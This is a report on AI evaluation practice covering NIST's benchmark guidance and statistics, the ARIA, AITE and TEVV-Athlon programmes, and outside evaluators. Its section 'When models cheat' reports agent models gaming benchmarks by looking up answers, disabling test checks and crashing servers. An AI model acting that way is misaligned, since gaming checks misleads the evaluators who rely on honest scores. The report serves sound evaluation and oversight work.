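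A convincing study of the framework's effects would be hard to run. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt the framework, so a simple comparison would make it look more effective than it is. Organisations that monitor their systems well also find more incidents, which could make them look worse. Because each organisation chooses its own subcategories, two that both follow the AI RMF may have done very different things. Researchers could get better evidence by picking some hospitals at random, helping them apply the framework, and then having outside reviewers count wrong answers from every hospital's chatbot in the same way.

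There are good reasons for flexibility even without such a study. A single set of tests, like a single set of pass marks in the AI Act, could not suit every system and would soon go out of date. A small clinic also would not have the resources to work through all 22 Measure subcategories.

These are good reasons to let organisations choose their own tests, but not to give legal protection to an organisation that kept no useful record of its tests. Texas could keep its defence but require companies that use it to have a few documents, such as dated test results and records of how the test differed from real use and which risks nobody measured. The hospital's one-page record already includes most of this.

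## NIST's guidance on running and analysing benchmark tests

In the AI RMF, NIST asks organisations to measure how well an AI system works, but leaves them to decide how to run the test. NIST has since published detailed advice on one common type of test, the automated benchmark evaluation. A model responds to a fixed set of questions or tasks, known as items, and a program or another language model marks the responses.

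CAISI, NIST's centre for evaluating advanced AI, published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. There was no sign of a final version by early December. A companion report from February, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. Following either document is voluntary.

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. Automated benchmarks can't answer every question about a model, but they are useful to organisations that lack time, expertise or money.

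Suppose an accounting firm wants a language model to answer its staff's questions about tax, and has found a public benchmark of 100 tax questions. If the firm followed CAISI's draft, it would work through nine practices in three stages.

### Setting the objective and choosing a benchmark

The firm first writes down what it wants to measure and how it will use the result. "To choose between model A and model B for answering junior accountants' questions about income tax" is a usable objective. "To find the model that is best at tax" is too vague, because filling in a tax return and planning a merger take different skills.

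It then checks whether the benchmark fits. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI wants evaluators to document what a benchmark measures, and whether it measures their goal directly or is a proxy. The tax benchmark is a proxy because its questions come from old exam papers and include all the necessary facts, while a busy accountant's questions will often leave some out.

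CAISI considers automated benchmarks best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Tax questions usually have a verifiable answer, but it can change with every budget, so the firm has to check the answer key against current law.

The firm should also worry about contamination. If the exam papers are online, the models may have trained on them, and a model that has memorised an answer may fail on a new question of the same kind. The firm could write its own questions and keep them private, but this would cost more, and the firm couldn't compare its results with anyone else's.

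### Reasoning effort, tools and the internet

The firm next designs its protocol, meaning all the procedures and settings that could affect the score. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft has four principles for this: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation (which the Code calls elicitation). These principles often conflict.

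Reasoning effort is a good example. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and users can set how much. More effort generally gives better results at a higher cost, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document that builds on CAISI's draft. Suppose model A answers 62 per cent of the questions correctly at low effort and 70 per cent at high effort, for eight times the price. If the firm tested A at low effort and B at high effort, it could mistake a difference in settings for a difference between models.

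Setting both to "high" does not fully solve this, because the same label can mean different amounts of computing at different developers. The firm could instead give each model the same maximum cost per question, and report the effort setting and actual cost next to each score. For AI agents, which take many steps and use tools, the draft also covers limits on tokens, time and cost, and rules for when to stop, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) by The Box Commons, a small group that works on AI safety standards.

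Smith reports that CAISI regards whether to allow internet access as an especially important choice. The accountants' model will look up current tax rules in daily use, so a test without the internet would be unrealistic. But with internet access, the model might find the exam's published answers. A saved copy of the tax authority's website would give it the rules without the answers.

The draft's remaining advice on this stage covers tracking results and finding bugs. For example, a marking program might reject "€1,200.00" because the answer key has "1200". Companies hosting the same model may also run it with different settings, some of which weaken it. The international network therefore advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

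### When models cheat

Even a well-chosen benchmark gives misleading scores if the model can score well without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI used an AI tool to search transcripts of the centre's past agent evaluations for cheating. They found cases of solution contamination, where the model gets hold of information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic marking.

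| Benchmark | How models cheated | Minimum share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3 per cent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1 per cent |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests their code had to pass | 0.2 per cent |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8 per cent |

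The first three rates would rarely change a conclusion, but the fourth could. If one model cheated at that rate and another never did, cheating alone would put the first almost five points ahead. These figures are lower bounds, and Hamin and Edelman expect that more capable models may find new ways to cheat.

NIST advises evaluators to read transcripts, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt. If the accounting firm's model can run code, for example, the answer key should not be on the same computer. NIST also encourages evaluators who report results for agents to explain how they reviewed the transcripts. This helps readers interpret a report of no cheating, which is weak evidence if nobody checked the transcripts for it.

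### Analysing and reporting the results

For the third stage, CAISI recommends that evaluators give a confidence interval or standard error with each score. According to its draft, scores are uncertain because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and because the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included.

NIST's draft also recommends that evaluators share the details of the test and consider publishing results for each item as well as the average. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

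The last practice is to make only qualified claims. The same scores can support the claim that "model B answered more of these 100 questions correctly than model A" without supporting the much broader claim that "model B is better at answering tax questions."

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate measure for each of these two claims. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all potential similar items.

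In symbols, let p<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the model answers item i correctly on any one run. Benchmark accuracy is the average of p<sub>i</sub> over the benchmark's n items:

(p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>)/n.

Generalised accuracy is the average over the whole population of similar items, most of which nobody has written.

The accounting firm runs model A five times on each of its 100 questions. A gets 350 of the 500 answers right, or 70 per cent. This is the best simple estimate of both kinds of accuracy, but its uncertainty is very different for each.

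If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of the scores is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose 0.15 of this is variance between items, because A answers some questions correctly more often than others. The other 0.06 is variance within items, because A sometimes answers the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

For benchmark accuracy, only the variance within items matters. The firm has tested every item in the benchmark, so there was no luck in which ones it picked. The standard error is

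√(0.06/500) ≈ 0.011.

For generalised accuracy, the firm also has to allow for the possibility that these 100 questions were unusually easy or hard for A:

√(0.15/100 + 0.06/500) ≈ 0.040.

The variance between items is divided by 100 and not by 500, because repeating a question doesn't provide a new one.

A common shortcut treats all 500 answers as independent, which gives √(0.21/500) ≈ 0.020. This is nearly twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy and about half the correct figure for generalised accuracy.

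| Method | Standard error | 95 per cent interval for model A |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.011 | 68 to 72 per cent |
| Generalised accuracy | 0.040 | 62 to 78 per cent |
| All answers treated as independent | 0.020 | 66 to 74 per cent |

More runs of each question would barely improve the firm's estimate of generalised accuracy. With 50 runs of each question instead of five, the standard error would fall only from 0.040 to 0.039. Asking 500 different questions once each would reduce it to 0.020, with the same number of answers as in the original test. The shortcut would then be correct, because each answer would come from a different question.

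### How the choice can reverse a claim

Model B takes the same test and gets 75 per cent, five points more than A. Its variance within items is also 0.06. For the 100 questions in the benchmark, the 95 per cent interval for B's lead is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.06/500 + 0.06/500) = 0.05 ± 0.030,

or 2 to 8 points. B is better on this benchmark.

But B's advantage may vary from question to question. It could be far ahead on pensions and behind on property. Suppose the difference between the two models' chances of a correct answer has a variance of 0.06 across questions. For the wider set of tax questions, the interval is

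0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.06/100 + 0.12/500) = 0.05 ± 0.057,

or about −1 to 11 points. The firm can no longer rule out that A is slightly better at this kind of question. It could report that B won on the benchmark, but it would not have shown that B is better at tax questions in general.

The shortcut of treating all the answers as independent gives an interval of 0.05 ± 0.055, which includes zero, so the firm would wrongly conclude that the result on the benchmark itself was unclear.

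If the lead stayed at five points, doubling the number of questions to 200 would narrow the wider interval to about 1 to 9 points, enough to favour B. Doubling the runs to ten per question would not be enough.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of real models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

The firm needs generalised accuracy here, because its staff will ask new questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for other purposes, such as checking later whether a software update has made the model worse on the same 100 questions. For that check, it doesn't matter how the questions were chosen.

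### The generalised linear mixed model

The formulas above need few assumptions. Keller and colleagues compare such methods with generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are well established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. A simple GLMM for right and wrong answers is

log(p<sub>mi</sub>/(1 − p<sub>mi</sub>)) = a<sub>m</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>, where d<sub>i</sub> ~ N(0, σ²).

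Here p<sub>mi</sub> is the chance that model m answers item i correctly on one run, a<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability and d<sub>i</sub> is the item's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

The model is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed number to estimate and the difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Treating the difficulties as random lets the benchmark's items represent a wider population. The model is "generalised" because it works for outcomes such as right or wrong as well as measurements such as height.

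A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of answering an item of average difficulty, where d is 0. On a hard item with a difficulty of 2, its chance is 27 per cent. To get generalised accuracy, the analyst averages over the whole distribution of difficulties:

∫ f(d)/(1 + e<sup>−(a − d)</sup>) dd,

where f is the density of that normal distribution. If σ is 2, the result is about 65 per cent. This is lower than the 73 per cent for an average item because the model loses more on hard items than it gains on easy ones.

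This simple version assumes that a difficult item is difficult for every model. B's advantage varies between questions, so the accounting firm would need to add a random term for each combination of model and item.

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) can give narrower intervals because its assumptions add information, but these intervals may be misleading if the assumptions are wrong. For example, a normal distribution would be a poor description of question difficulty in a benchmark with only very easy and very hard questions. The analyst can check for this by plotting the estimated difficulties.

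### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the methods on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores for each model but different margins of error. For generalised accuracy, a simple average over the questions gave the widest intervals, using several runs per question gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. The simple average's intervals were valid for generalised accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who used them to compare models on benchmark accuracy would miss real differences.

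The GLMM also estimated how hard each question was. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. But the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The labels may be poor, or different questions may be hard for people and for models. Either way, an evaluator who used the labels to pick "easy" and "hard" questions would not get the range of difficulty she expected.

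Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show that similar average scores can hide different patterns of error. The models scored about 83 per cent on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, results varied more between questions but were more consistent when a model repeated the same question. A developer could therefore look for the specific penguin questions that models tend to get wrong. On the logic task, more of the errors appeared in some runs but not others.

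The method in AI 800-3 is a clear improvement on reporting a bare percentage, but its intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. Generalised accuracy assumes that the items resemble a random sample of a wider population, and benchmark authors rarely choose questions at random. The firm's interval of 62 to 78 per cent does not account for the possibility that its exam papers contain too few questions about self-employed people, or for contamination or mistakes in the answer key. NIST warns that evaluators sometimes generalise results beyond the test setting without justification, and lists how well tests before deployment predict later performance as an open question.

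### Comments on the draft

Researchers at Princeton University called the draft a solid foundation but objected that benchmark tests measure almost only capability. Their own study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. It measured four aspects of reliability:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with rewording, changed data formats and technical faults
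- **Predictability:** whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- **Safety:** how much harm its failures cause

In models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the models are now at least a year old, but their argument doesn't depend on the trend. Suppose model C always answers the same 70 of the firm's 100 questions correctly, while model D has a 70 per cent chance on every question. Both are 70 per cent accurate. Over five runs, C gets the same 70 questions right every time, but D gets only about 17 right in all five, because 0.7<sup>5</sup> is 0.17. The firm could find out which topics C fails on and send those to a specialist, which it could not do with D.

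The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas in the draft the number of runs is mainly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want evaluators to test reworded questions, compare an agent's confidence with its results, and report the worst failures as well as the average. The draft already describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

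AI 800-3 partly addresses this, since its split between variance within and between items would distinguish C from D. It does not cover rewording or the severity of mistakes. The main objection to the full proposal is its cost. If the firm asked each question in three wordings and ran each wording five times, it would pay for 1,500 answers instead of 500. That seems reasonable for an agent that files tax returns on its own, but less so for a chatbot whose answers an accountant will check. The researchers similarly say that 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for a system that assists people but too low for one that replaces them.

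Civil rights groups were more concerned about the first stage. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, argues that a well-run test can still miss discrimination if detecting it was not part of the objective. The alliance tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race. People who checked the raw data found made-up answers and faulty prompts that automatic scoring had missed. The alliance also warned that a test can break if the language model that marks the answers is withdrawn by its developer.

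The groups asked NIST to add two checks to the objectives for high-stakes uses such as housing and employment. One is for disparate treatment, where a system responds differently to identical inputs from people in different groups. The other is for disparate impact, where its results put one group at a disadvantage. They also want evaluators to record whether a benchmark can detect such differences, and NIST to support new benchmarks for these fields.

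Some requests in the letter are for NIST to "require" things, which a voluntary guide cannot do. But recording whether a benchmark can detect differences between groups would take only a few lines. An employer could then see that a high score for extracting job histories from CVs is not evidence about discrimination.

The check for disparate treatment must also account for variation between repeated runs. Suppose the CV-screening company from earlier changes only the names on its test CVs and finds that 7 per cent of decisions change. If 6 per cent change when it runs identical CVs twice, the names may have had little effect. Without the second test, the company would greatly overestimate the problem.

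The Box Commons argued that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and should explain when to repeat one, for example after a model update. It also asked for advice on tests that certifiers and insurers rely on, because these readers may not understand confidence intervals.

NIST said in advance that it did not plan to publish the comments, and it does not appear to have replied to them publicly. Outsiders therefore can't tell which suggestions it has accepted. On 24 November, before any final version of AI 800-2 had appeared, it opened comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

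### The international network's version

The draft has already influenced other governments' guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the EU, published a list of areas of agreement in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presented the list as reflecting CAISI's work, including the draft. NIST has an interest in claiming credit, but the network's fuller July document supports the claim. That document names AI 800-2 as the most notable of the guides it builds on, and refers readers to AI 800-2 for more detail on nearly every step.

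| | CAISI's draft | The network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators |
| AI agents | Covered | Out of scope, though many practices apply |
| Analysis and reporting | One of the three stages | Asks for uncertainty estimates, but leaves out how to interpret results |
| Status | Draft open for comments until March 2026 | Complete |

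The network also gives practical advice on elicitation. It says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes is tuning prompts on the same items that produce the final score. It suggests splitting the items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result.

This makes a small benchmark much less precise. If the accounting firm kept only 25 of its 100 questions for the final test, with the same variances and five runs per question, its margin of error for generalised accuracy would double from 8 to 16 percentage points. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more. The firm would do better to tune on a few dozen questions from another source and keep all 100 for the final test.

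The network also asks evaluators to report signs that a model recognised the test, check automatic marking against human judgement on a sample, and record the exact version of the model and code. It left open what evaluators with little money should do first. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute has since recommended that they start with light tests and ask which results would change a decision. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold dangerous test data.

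The document also connects NIST's advice with EU law, since it refers to the Code's requirements for validity and reproducibility and the EU is a member of the network. A signatory to the Code could therefore cite the document when explaining its methods to the AI Office, though the Code requires more than accepted practice.

### Who reports results this way

The clearest adopters so far are the government institutes that helped write the guidance. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with others on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The chart of the results shows a 95 per cent confidence interval for each model. Its caption does not specify whether the intervals are for benchmark or generalised accuracy, although AI 800-3 recommends specifying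 this.

There is little public evidence that developers have changed their reporting because of NIST's guidance. Signatories of the EU Code have a stronger reason to calculate the uncertainty in their results, since doing so helps them show internal validity. However, they may include the margins of error only in their confidential Model Reports.

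## NIST's test programmes with human users and unseen data

A benchmark of medical questions can't measure whether a patient will misunderstand a correct answer, and its scores mean little if the model trained on the questions. NIST has a programme for each problem. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), launched in 2024, has people use AI applications and studies their conversations. AITE (Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation), launched in July 2026, tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST has also drafted TEVV-Athlon, a method organisations can use to design their own assessments.

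NIST has evaluated thousands of AI systems, mostly for accuracy and robustness. But under the AI RMF, organisations should also show that a system works in conditions similar to deployment, and ARIA puts this into practice, according to SoS-VO's *NIST Launches ARIA, a New Program to Advance Sociotechnical Testing and Evaluation*. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division involved, said that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe how well a complex AI system performs (GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

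### The ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. All seven were chatbots built on large language models. NIST tested them in three harmless scenarios, each a stand-in for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the chatbot should do | Risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|
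| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Revealing private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that fit the user's diet | Harmful bias and other risks of personalised answers |
| Pathfinder | Give factual travel advice | Stating false information confidently |

NIST used stand-ins for sensitive information, such as the ending of a television series, which let volunteers attack the chatbots without exposing anyone's secrets. However, a chatbot that doesn't reveal an ending may still reveal medical records, which people would try much harder to get.

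NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- **Model testing:** an engineer typically ran a fixed script of three to eight prompts. The travel script, for example, asks how a route would change for a friend in a wheelchair.
- **Red-teaming:** 51 people tried to make the chatbots break their rules. A chatbot could fail by revealing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information.
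- **Field testing:** 19 people used the chatbots to look up a series, plan a meal or plan a trip of their own choosing. They could talk for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

Field testing was only partly realistic, because NIST gave people the task and they knew they were in a test. NIST calls the setting "pseudo-real world conditions".

Seven annotators then judged the 508 conversations, making 1,582 annotations in total (NIST, 2025). They assessed, for example, whether an answer was up to date, whether it contained unnecessary material and whether the chatbot had broken a rule. If each annotation took ten minutes, the work would have taken about 260 hours, not counting training.

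### How CoRIx combines the results

The annotations and questionnaires feed into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which is a "measurement tree". At the bottom of the tree are individual answers, and each level above summarises the one below. A reader can start with the overall score and trace it down to the answers behind it. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe how NIST calculates the score:

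1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk.
2. Combine all the answers to each question.
3. Combine the questions separately for annotators and for testers.
4. Average the annotators' and testers' scores within each level of testing.
5. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

The table shows the main scores for one of the meal planners.

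| Level of testing | Annotators | Testers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | None | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| **Overall (highest)** | | | **6.30** |

Taking the highest result is cautious because a good score in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another. But the overall score then depends entirely on the worst level, even if that level has the least data. Here, the 6.30 comes from a short script.

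### What the pilot found

NIST published example scores of 2.88 for the travel planner, 4.29 for the TV chatbot and 6.30 for the meal planner. The applications performed different tasks, so the scores don't show which was best. Across all three, Greenberg and colleagues found more favourable than unfavourable judgements. The recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and broken rules.

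The meal planner did much worse with the script than with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons: users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on automated prompts, or the script may not resemble real use. The script gives some support to the last explanation. It contains a request for hamburgers and hot dogs that are "the more raw, the better", then one for a version suitable for someone with coeliac disease, and then a question about whether there shouldn't be some cheese. A person would normally respond to what the chatbot had just said, which a fixed script can't do.

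Field testers noticed problems with the TV chatbot that scripted testing had missed. They found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, with a risk score of 5.00 on each, while model testing gave it 2.29 overall. The same testers gave it 0.0 for revealing spoilers, but annotators scored its rule-breaking in those conversations at 3.26. Testers and annotators may have been judging different things, since withholding permitted information also breaks the rules. A chatbot that was too careful about spoilers could get this combination of scores.

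Even annotators found the conversations difficult to judge. In one set of 964 risk annotations, they recorded a broken rule in 185 and none in 445. They could not decide in 111, and they made no decision in the other 223 because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question. A smaller set that NIST calls "calibrated" has 49 broken rules in 267 annotations (18 per cent), compared with 29 per cent of the clear decisions in the larger set. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbots would break rules in ordinary use, because the annotations include conversations in which red-teamers were trying to cause failures.

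### Limits of the pilot

Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models, because CoRIx does not yet account for uncertainty. The uncertainty could be large. If all 19 field testers had tried the same chatbot and four had been dissatisfied, the 95 per cent interval for the share of dissatisfied users would run from about 9 to 43 per cent.

The score also depends on how NIST combines the answers. NIST uses the median for field testers' answers, which gives the TV chatbot 5.00 for user perceptions. The mean of the same five question scores is 3.33, and using it would have reduced the chatbot's overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

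Some of the questions may not measure the application at all. The annotators' score for superfluous content was 4.69 for all three applications in red-teaming, and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three chatbots doing different tasks are unlikely to have such similar scores by coincidence. The category that includes this question had only 65 annotations from two annotators, so the similarity may come from how NIST processed a small amount of data.

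The pilot also covered only one of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, whether a system is valid and reliable. It did not measure what happened after the conversation. Field testers said in the questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but the example scores do not use these answers, which are some of the pilot's best evidence on whether people would act on bad advice.

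NIST chose which questions counted towards the score only after the testing. For future evaluations, it plans to choose them during design, consider giving some more weight, and add uncertainty estimates. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run ARIA-style evaluations.

### AITE's hidden data

AITE tests models on unseen data, without human users. Outside experts give NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment. The developers learn their scores but do not get the data, so they can't train on it. NIST says in its *FAQs* that it protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

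Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. NIST (2026) tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and margins of error. It wants to have hundreds of tests eventually, but will accept very few additional tests and models in the initial phase.

The first three tests all require a model to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their size and metrics.

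| Test | Task | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that can trap single electrons) | Recognise the state of a device from a chart of its electrical response | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome | Help to check genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognise emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines missed events and false alarms |

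These are practical problems for the people who supply such data. For example, researchers often tune quantum dot devices by trial and error, which becomes unworkable as the devices get bigger.

AITE started with results from a single model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". In the quantum dot test, the model gives the probabilities that each image shows one dot, two dots or none, and NIST compares them with an expert's. NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports a mean squared error of 0.27, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 0.30.

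It is hard to tell whether this score is good without knowing the exact formula. Suppose the expert is always certain and a model uses no information from the image, always giving each of the three answers a probability of one third. That model would score 0.22 if NIST averages the squared errors over the three probabilities, and 0.67 if it adds them up. Example Model 1 did worse than that model under the first formula but much better under the second.

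Hidden data also doesn't completely prevent developers from fitting their models to the test. Suppose a developer submitted 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 0.27, where lower is better. If luck affected each score independently, the best score would be about 0.24. The effect would be smaller if the versions made the same mistakes, but a developer could still gain by submitting many versions and advertising the best result. NIST posts every submitted system's results and names the organisation behind it, so readers could look up the other 19 scores.

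NIST also warns that a model may perform differently on new data and tasks. A model's low error rate on genetic images is no evidence that it can give patients sound advice about their genes.

### TEVV-Athlon

The hospital with the chatbot for surgical patients could not get the evidence it needs from either programme, because ARIA has no surgical scenario and AITE does not involve patients. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for building a custom assessment. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

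Marks (2026) names the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The hospital might use them as follows.

| Stage | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | State its goal, which is that patients arrive properly prepared for surgery |
| Define and construct | Decide what to measure and design the tests |
| Apply and measure | Run the tests and collect the data |
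| Synthesise and interrogate | Interpret the results, look for gaps and decide whether to launch |

NIST divides the assessment into Events, Tools and Blocks. The organisation uses Events and Tools to test its system and produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For the hospital, an Event could be a trial in which patients use the chatbot before their operations. A Tool could be a checklist that nurses complete when each patient arrives. A Block could be whether the patient stopped taking blood thinners on time.

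The hospital could then discover that patients misunderstand advice that pharmacists had marked correct. It could also combine this trial with a benchmark and a red-teaming session. According to Marks, NIST recommends several complementary methods because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, sees the lack of a standard list of tests as a strength. He argues that organisations can get good at proving they completed an assessment without finding out whether it covered the right risk. But flexibility also lets a supplier design an assessment that its product will pass. Marks would therefore ask what an evaluation left untested and whether a supplier's results apply to the buyer's intended use.

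### Realistic or repeatable

The three approaches have different strengths.

| | ARIA | AITE | TEVV-Athlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, because people do much of the testing and all of the annotation | Low for developers; experts have to prepare each dataset | Depends on the tests chosen |
| Realism | Real people, but with set tasks | Specialist data, but narrow tasks and no users | Can include outcomes in real use |
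| Repeatability | High for the script, low for human testers | High | Low if the tests rely on people |
| Resistance to training on the test | Low for the published script, higher for people's new questions | High while the data stay hidden | Depends on whether the tests are secret or new |

Human testers make a test more realistic but harder to repeat. If ARIA's field testers gave a new version of the meal planner a better score, the new version could be better, or the testers could have asked easier questions. AITE can test two versions on the same 641 images, so any difference in their scores is fairly sure to come from the models.

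Measuring realistic outcomes also requires large samples when failures are rare. Suppose the hospital gives 200 patients the chatbot and another 200 a leaflet. Six of the chatbot group and 14 of the leaflet group arrive still taking their blood thinners. The chatbot looks better by 4 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 8 points. The hospital would need about 460 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

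Developers can train a model on a fixed list of questions more easily than on the questions human testers will ask. NIST printed ARIA's entire script in the pilot report, so later models may have been trained on it. NIST also planned to publish anonymised conversations from each series of evaluations, according to its *ARIA Design Document*. Publishing them would let other researchers check the annotations, and new testers would still ask new questions.

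Greenberg and colleagues argue that measurement trees could also make gaming harder. By their definition, one application has a better tree than another only if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. A developer therefore could not get a better tree by raising the overall score at the expense of, say, natural dialogue. But the example trees contain more than 30 scores each, so random variation would often leave neither of two versions with a better tree.

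An organisation with a limited budget can combine the two approaches. The hospital could test the software on a hidden set of patients' questions after every update, and repeat the trial with real patients only after major changes. Whenever the trial revealed a new kind of mistake, the hospital could add similar questions to the hidden set. The cheaper test would gradually become more realistic, but the hospital would have to rerun old versions of the software on the new questions to keep its scores comparable.

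### Use outside NIST

No organisation outside NIST appears to have published a CoRIx score or a completed TEVV-Athlon. The five organisations in the ARIA pilot let NIST test their applications, which does not show that they adopted its method. Developers can take part in AITE, but NIST runs the tests.

This work is at an early stage, with the ARIA planning manual less than three months old and TEVV-Athlon still a draft. Greenberg and colleagues expect measurement trees to need time and resources before they are widely adopted, partly because organisations may have to pay for studies with human participants. The team has released its code, which removes one obstacle to adoption. When NIST launched ARIA, it suggested that the consortium attached to what was then the US AI Safety Institute might eventually help produce such evaluations on a larger scale.

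Companies also have little regulatory reason to pay for an ARIA-style test. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme is not designed for oversight, reporting or certification.

Other evaluators are using similar methods. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes field testing and red-teaming in the places where organisations use AI. It uses a different framework, CIRCLE, so it shows interest in realistic testing but does not show that NIST's methods have spread.

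## Independence, access and publication rights of outside evaluators

A developer has a commercial interest in a reassuring result, so an outsider's test can be more credible than the developer's own. Under NIST's Measure 1.3, an organisation's own staff can act as assessors if they were not front-line developers of the system. The EU Code normally requires evaluators from outside the company as well.

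Hiring an outside evaluator does not by itself make a result credible. Suppose the invented company asks an outside firm to check its new hacking model's score of 38 per cent. If the firm hopes for more work from the company, it may hesitate to report a higher score. If it can test only the public version, that version's safeguards may hide what the model can do. If it has only three days, it could rerun some of the company's tasks but probably not write and debug new ones. If the company can veto publication, the public may see only the results the company likes.

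### Testing before release

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect any trade secrets they see.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is a "similarly safe or safer" model. The second is when the signatory searched early, promptly notified the evaluators it identified and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a search. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, for instance by widening its safety margin.

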